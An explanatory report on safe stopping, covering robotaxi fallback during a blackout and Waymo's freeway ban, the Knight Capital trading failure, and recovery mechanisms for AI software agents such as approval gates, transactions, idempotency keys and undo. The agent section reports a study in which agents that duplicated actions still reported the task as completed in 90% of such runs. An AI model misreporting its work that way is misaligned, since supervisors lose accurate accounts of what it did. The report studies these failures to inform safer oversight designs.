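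A Waymo car at a dark signal faces a simpler version of the problem, because it is already stationary when it sends its query to remote staff. If no answer comes, it stays where it is. A queue of 740 cars for a staff of ten has much the same effect as a failed link. The car should therefore send its query early, while it can still pull up at the kerb before the junction, and it should pull up there if no answer arrives within a set time.

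### Waymo's changes and its critics

After the blackout, Waymo began updating its software to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The Cyprus Mail also reports that the company was revising its confirmation process, which dated from its early deployment, to suit its larger fleet. Both changes should reduce the number of confirmation requests, the cheaper remedy in the queue example. They also rely more on the software at junctions where it would previously have requested confirmation from a person.

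Koopman told the same outlet that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. His concern is reasonable, because an earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads and damage the mobile network at the same time. Information about a power cut would solve only the traffic light problem.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including one requiring a backup for catastrophic failures. A second centre in another city would help if the first lost power, but it would shorten the queue only if it had spare staff.

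Both critics also proposed extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, which the queue example gives some support to. In the same blackout, a company with 80 cars would need about 13 people and might find them by calling in colleagues, but it could hardly find 133 that way. Fleet size is only a rough guide, though, because a large fleet that rarely needs remote help may require fewer people than a small one that often does. A regulator could instead require a company to demonstrate how long its cars would wait for help if a whole district lost power.

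### What regulators have done

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. The DMV said that the car's fallback manoeuvre, the pullover, had increased the risk of further injury. It also accused Cruise of not disclosing the manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's lawyers found that employees had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials but had not pointed out the dragging. Koopman considers this failure to communicate, more than the crash itself, the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations.

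After the December 2025 blackout, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission both said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also talking to Waymo and other companies about emergencies and was drafting rules setting standards for remote drivers.

The DMV took stronger action on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department's finding that repeated incursions into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed work area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026)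 reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

Waymo had already tried to correct the problem by pausing freeway rides in May and recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June, after several had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. The company said the latest incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that service on California's surface streets was to continue.

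The stated reasons for the ban do not concern fallback. The cars on the freeways failed to slow down or stay out, unlike the cars in San Francisco's blackout, which stopped when they should have continued. Fallback is still indirectly involved, because a car that does not recognise a closed lane never starts its fallback, just as it would not for an obstacle it fails to detect. Three cars entered the same closure, which also suggests that they shared the error, as cars running the same software would.

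In an earlier incident, in May 2026, a Waymo sped up in a construction zone with police behind it, its passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. The ban leaves open what a car should do once it is among workers and machinery. If it stops at once, it might block their vehicles or leave its passengers in danger, but if it drives on, it might hit someone. The right response depends on how well the car can see the people around it, and its ability to do so is doubtful if it has just missed the signs and cones.

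To regain access to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Software that responds more cautiously to cones will probably stop the cars or request help more often. Stopping is more dangerous on a freeway than at a city junction, so the DMV would need to examine where the cars stop as well as whether they detect the cones.

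## Safe stopping for trading systems and AI software agents

Software that trades shares, moves money or manages servers can leave accounts, files or servers in an unsafe state when it stops. Ending the program may take only a fraction of a second, but that does not sell the shares it bought, restore the files it deleted or complete a half-finished payment. The safe state therefore has to be a condition of the accounts, files and servers, not of the program. For a trading system, that might mean no open orders and no holdings large enough to cause losses the firm cannot afford.

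### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

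The program at fault split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had updated it over the previous days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the flag that had once switched this function on. A counter originally stopped the function once the customer's order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function. When flagged orders reached the missed server, it kept sending new orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

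The program made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion short, which it would have to buy back.

No automatic limit stopped the program. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million limit could have stopped the orders almost at once. This is a rough estimate, because the pace may have varied and the account also held other positions. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, and a rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to have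 controls that block orders above a preset limit.

Comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it could also have caught the fault. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program has bought 1,000, any further order is wrong. This check works like the monitor in a Simplex system, with a very simple backup that sends no orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not tell the program.

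Staff also had a chance to intervene before the market opened, when Knight's systems sent them 97 automatic e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The attempted repair made the problem worse. While the program was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Orders with the flag then activated the old function on those servers as well. The previous version contained the fault, so returning to it failed here, although doing so is often a sensible response to a bad update.

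The SEC wrote that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting has a great advantage over repair because staff don't have to diagnose the fault first. It would not have removed the positions Knight already held, though, and their value could have kept changing while the firm sold them. Stopping early is safer mainly because it leaves a firm with fewer unwanted positions to sell.

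Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send faulty orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over the August 2012 failure, the agency's first enforcement action under the 2010 rule.

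### Blocking an action when no answer comes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what other software to run, for example to edit files, send messages or charge a card. Designers can require a check or a person's approval before such an action. They then have to decide what happens if no answer arrives. If the system blocks by default, the action does not run, just as a train's air brakes engage when they lose pressure.

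*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and holds its outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. The system checks the task as a whole before it makes the changes permanent or sends anything. If an approval times out, it discards the changes, just as it would after a refusal. Each approval covers one action, one destination and a limited period, so the agent can't use an old approval for something else.

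Checking the whole task matters because each command can look harmless on its own. In one test, an agent ran a clean-up command in a folder it had permission to use. Cordon counted the files the command would delete and, because the number exceeded a set limit, cancelled the deletion before it reached the real files. A filter that checked only folder permissions could have let the command through.

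Grosvenor and colleagues likewise place fixed rules between their learned models and any consequential action. In all such designs, a blocked action can leave a job unfinished. A queue also forms if many agents wait for the same few people, as happens with robotaxis in a blackout.

### A transfer stopped halfway

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to move $300 from account A, which holds $1,000, to account B, which holds $200. Someone halts the agent after it debits A but before it credits B. The halt works perfectly, but A now holds $700 and B still holds $200, so $300 is missing.

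A database transaction prevents this by grouping the two changes so that either both take effect or neither does. They become permanent at a single moment, called the commit.

| When the agent is halted | Balances without a transaction | Balances with a transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debit | A $1,000, B $200 | A $1,000, B $200 |
| Between the debit and the credit | A $700, B $200 | A $1,000, B $200 |
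| After the credit, before the commit | A $700, B $500 | A $1,000, B $200 |
| After the commit | A $700, B $500 | A $700, B $500 |

With the transaction, the accounts always total $1,200, so an operator can halt the agent at any moment.

If the accounts are at two banks that don't share a transaction, the agent needs another way to recover. It could save account A's balance beforehand, as a checkpoint, and restore it later. However, if a $50 deposit reaches A after the debit, the account holds $750, and restoring the old balance of $1,000 would erase the deposit.

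A compensating action avoids this by making a new change that offsets the first one. Paying $300 back into A raises the balance from $750 to $1,050, which is correct. But the refund doesn't undo every effect of the first change. If an $800 rent payment was due while A held only $750, the bank may have rejected it, leaving the rent unpaid even after the $300 is refunded.

The order of the steps also affects how easily the agent can recover. If it credited B first and then stopped, the owner of B might spend the money before anyone could take it back. Debiting A first leaves the money in neither account for a while, but nobody can spend it during that time.

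### Actions that are safe to repeat

A restarted agent may not know whether its last action succeeded. If it asked a bank to credit B and got no reply, the request may have been lost, or the bank may have paid B and its confirmation may have been lost. Repeating the request is right in the first case but pays B twice in the second.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The bank carries out a request with a given key only once and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation.

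*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking account B before trying again is not enough to prevent a double payment, because the first request may still be on its way. Suppose an agent always repeats a lost payment within ten minutes. If the original request is only delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, the agent sees the same evidence during those ten minutes as if the request were lost, so it sends the payment again and the bank makes both.

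Li tested how often this happens with nine language models and six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. Across 25,930 runs, the test system injected faults into the agents' requests and recorded every action that took effect. The table gives the results for the strongest models when they were told to do everything exactly once.

| Injected fault | Runs with a duplicated action |
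|---|---|
| The action succeeds but the confirmation is lost | 0.5% |
| The request is delayed and takes effect later | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% |

Weaker models created a duplicate after a lost confirmation in 18% of runs. Using a better model helps with this problem, but reasoning alone can't solve the other two. When every service accepted idempotency keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the overall share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

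Waiting longer is a poor substitute. In one version of the test, delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 13% of delays (ln(2) ÷ ln(180)) would last more than an hour. When the services kept their original rules, automatic retries by the software around the model reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A supervisor who read only that report would usually miss the mistake, so recovery needs a record from the service. These rates apply to faults that the test injected. The number of duplicates an agent causes in real use also depends on how often requests are delayed or delivered twice, which the experiment doesn't measure.

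### Tests of agents that can undo their work

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting people judge an agent's actions after seeing the results, provided they can undo those actions. The agent can hold a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, which makes undoing reliable but can make other users wait. Alternatively, a language model can write a reverse operation. This lets other users continue, but the operation may be wrong. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an e-mail, the design limits the agent's permissions. The paper explains these choices well but reports no measurements of how often recovery works.

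Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo in a system of agents that repair cloud services. STRATUS saves the state of the service before each repair, runs up to 20 commands and then calculates how serious the remaining problem is:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* set how much each item counts. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise it reverses the commands, starting with the last. In an example from the paper, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. A faulty update raises it from 15 to 30, so STRATUS brings the severity back to 15 and tries something else.

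STRATUS is meant to either reject commands it can't undo or replace them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

The researchers compared three versions on 13 simulated failures, all using the language model GPT-4o.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
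| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

Repeated attempts helped little without undo, apparently because each failed repair left the service in worse condition for the next attempt. This is the most direct evidence here that recovery both limits damage and helps an agent do its job. But it comes from only 13 problems and a model from 2024. A stronger model might get more repairs right the first time and gain less from undo.

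STRATUS also repaired 9 of 18 failures in a second set of tests, but that result is less convincing because in eight problems it relied on the injected fault disappearing when the affected program restarted. According to the paper, restarting may not fix lasting faults, such as a wrong setting.

The severity formula counts only alerts, broken agreements and unhealthy machines, so an agent that deleted customer records without triggering any of these would appear to have done no harm. The ban on irreversible commands would have to prevent the deletion, but the researchers concede that their rules may not catch every destructive command. The guarantee also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which is hard when customers keep using the service, as the $50 deposit illustrates. *POLAR* (2026), a later proposal for preventing harmful agent actions, objects that people can audit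 the recovery path in STRATUS only after the event.

Cordon's rollback test was even smaller, with five scripted failures. The researchers rolled each one back and checked whether the agent could resume. All 15 checks passed, and the typical rollback took about 4 milliseconds. In a separate test of 45 risky tasks, Cordon blocked the harmful action in all 45, while versions of existing defences blocked 14. The researchers had built those tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is only weak evidence of how Cordon would handle other risks.

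Cordon can restore only the files and settings it controls. If it crashes while a command is running, it can't determine how much of the command took effect, so it flags the case for a person to review. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. These precautions are slower than full automation, but they avoid Knight's mistake of acting on a live system before knowing what state it was in.

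*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses actions that take effect outside the agent's own system. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. The RAC software records each booking and its reference number. It first retries the car booking, then looks for an alternative, and if both fail, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Ordinary code cancels the bookings using the record, so the language model doesn't have to keep track of them. On complex problems, this approach used 1.5 to 8 times less time and computation than leaving the recovery to a language model.

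If the software finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects. STRATUS instead refuses the action. The assumption is harmless for a tool that looks up flight times but dangerous for one that sends e-mails or permanently deletes files. Perera and colleagues call it a simplification that may need more work. Blocking such tools by default, except those explicitly listed as read-only, would be safer.

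### Recovery outside the laboratory

Few researchers have studied recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified, or about 6%. Some of those works did not need a rollback mechanism, but the survey found none that tested whether an agent could reverse its effects on other systems after its permission had expired.

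Some companies already use agents to run cloud services. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, one system, XiHe, assisted with over 3,000 incidents in 12 months and cut the time to find their causes by about 26%. Another, DualLane, had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year. Neither figure shows how often an agent damaged something or whether anyone could repair it. Every such report came from the company that built the agent, and nobody had independently replicated the results.

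The evidence for vehicles has serious gaps too, but much of it comes from accident investigators or from reports that regulators require. To judge software agents in the same way, an investigator would need to know how many actions an agent took, how many needed reversing, how many reversals worked and what damage remained. Companies whose agents can undo their work should already have much of this data, because undoing work requires a record of every action.
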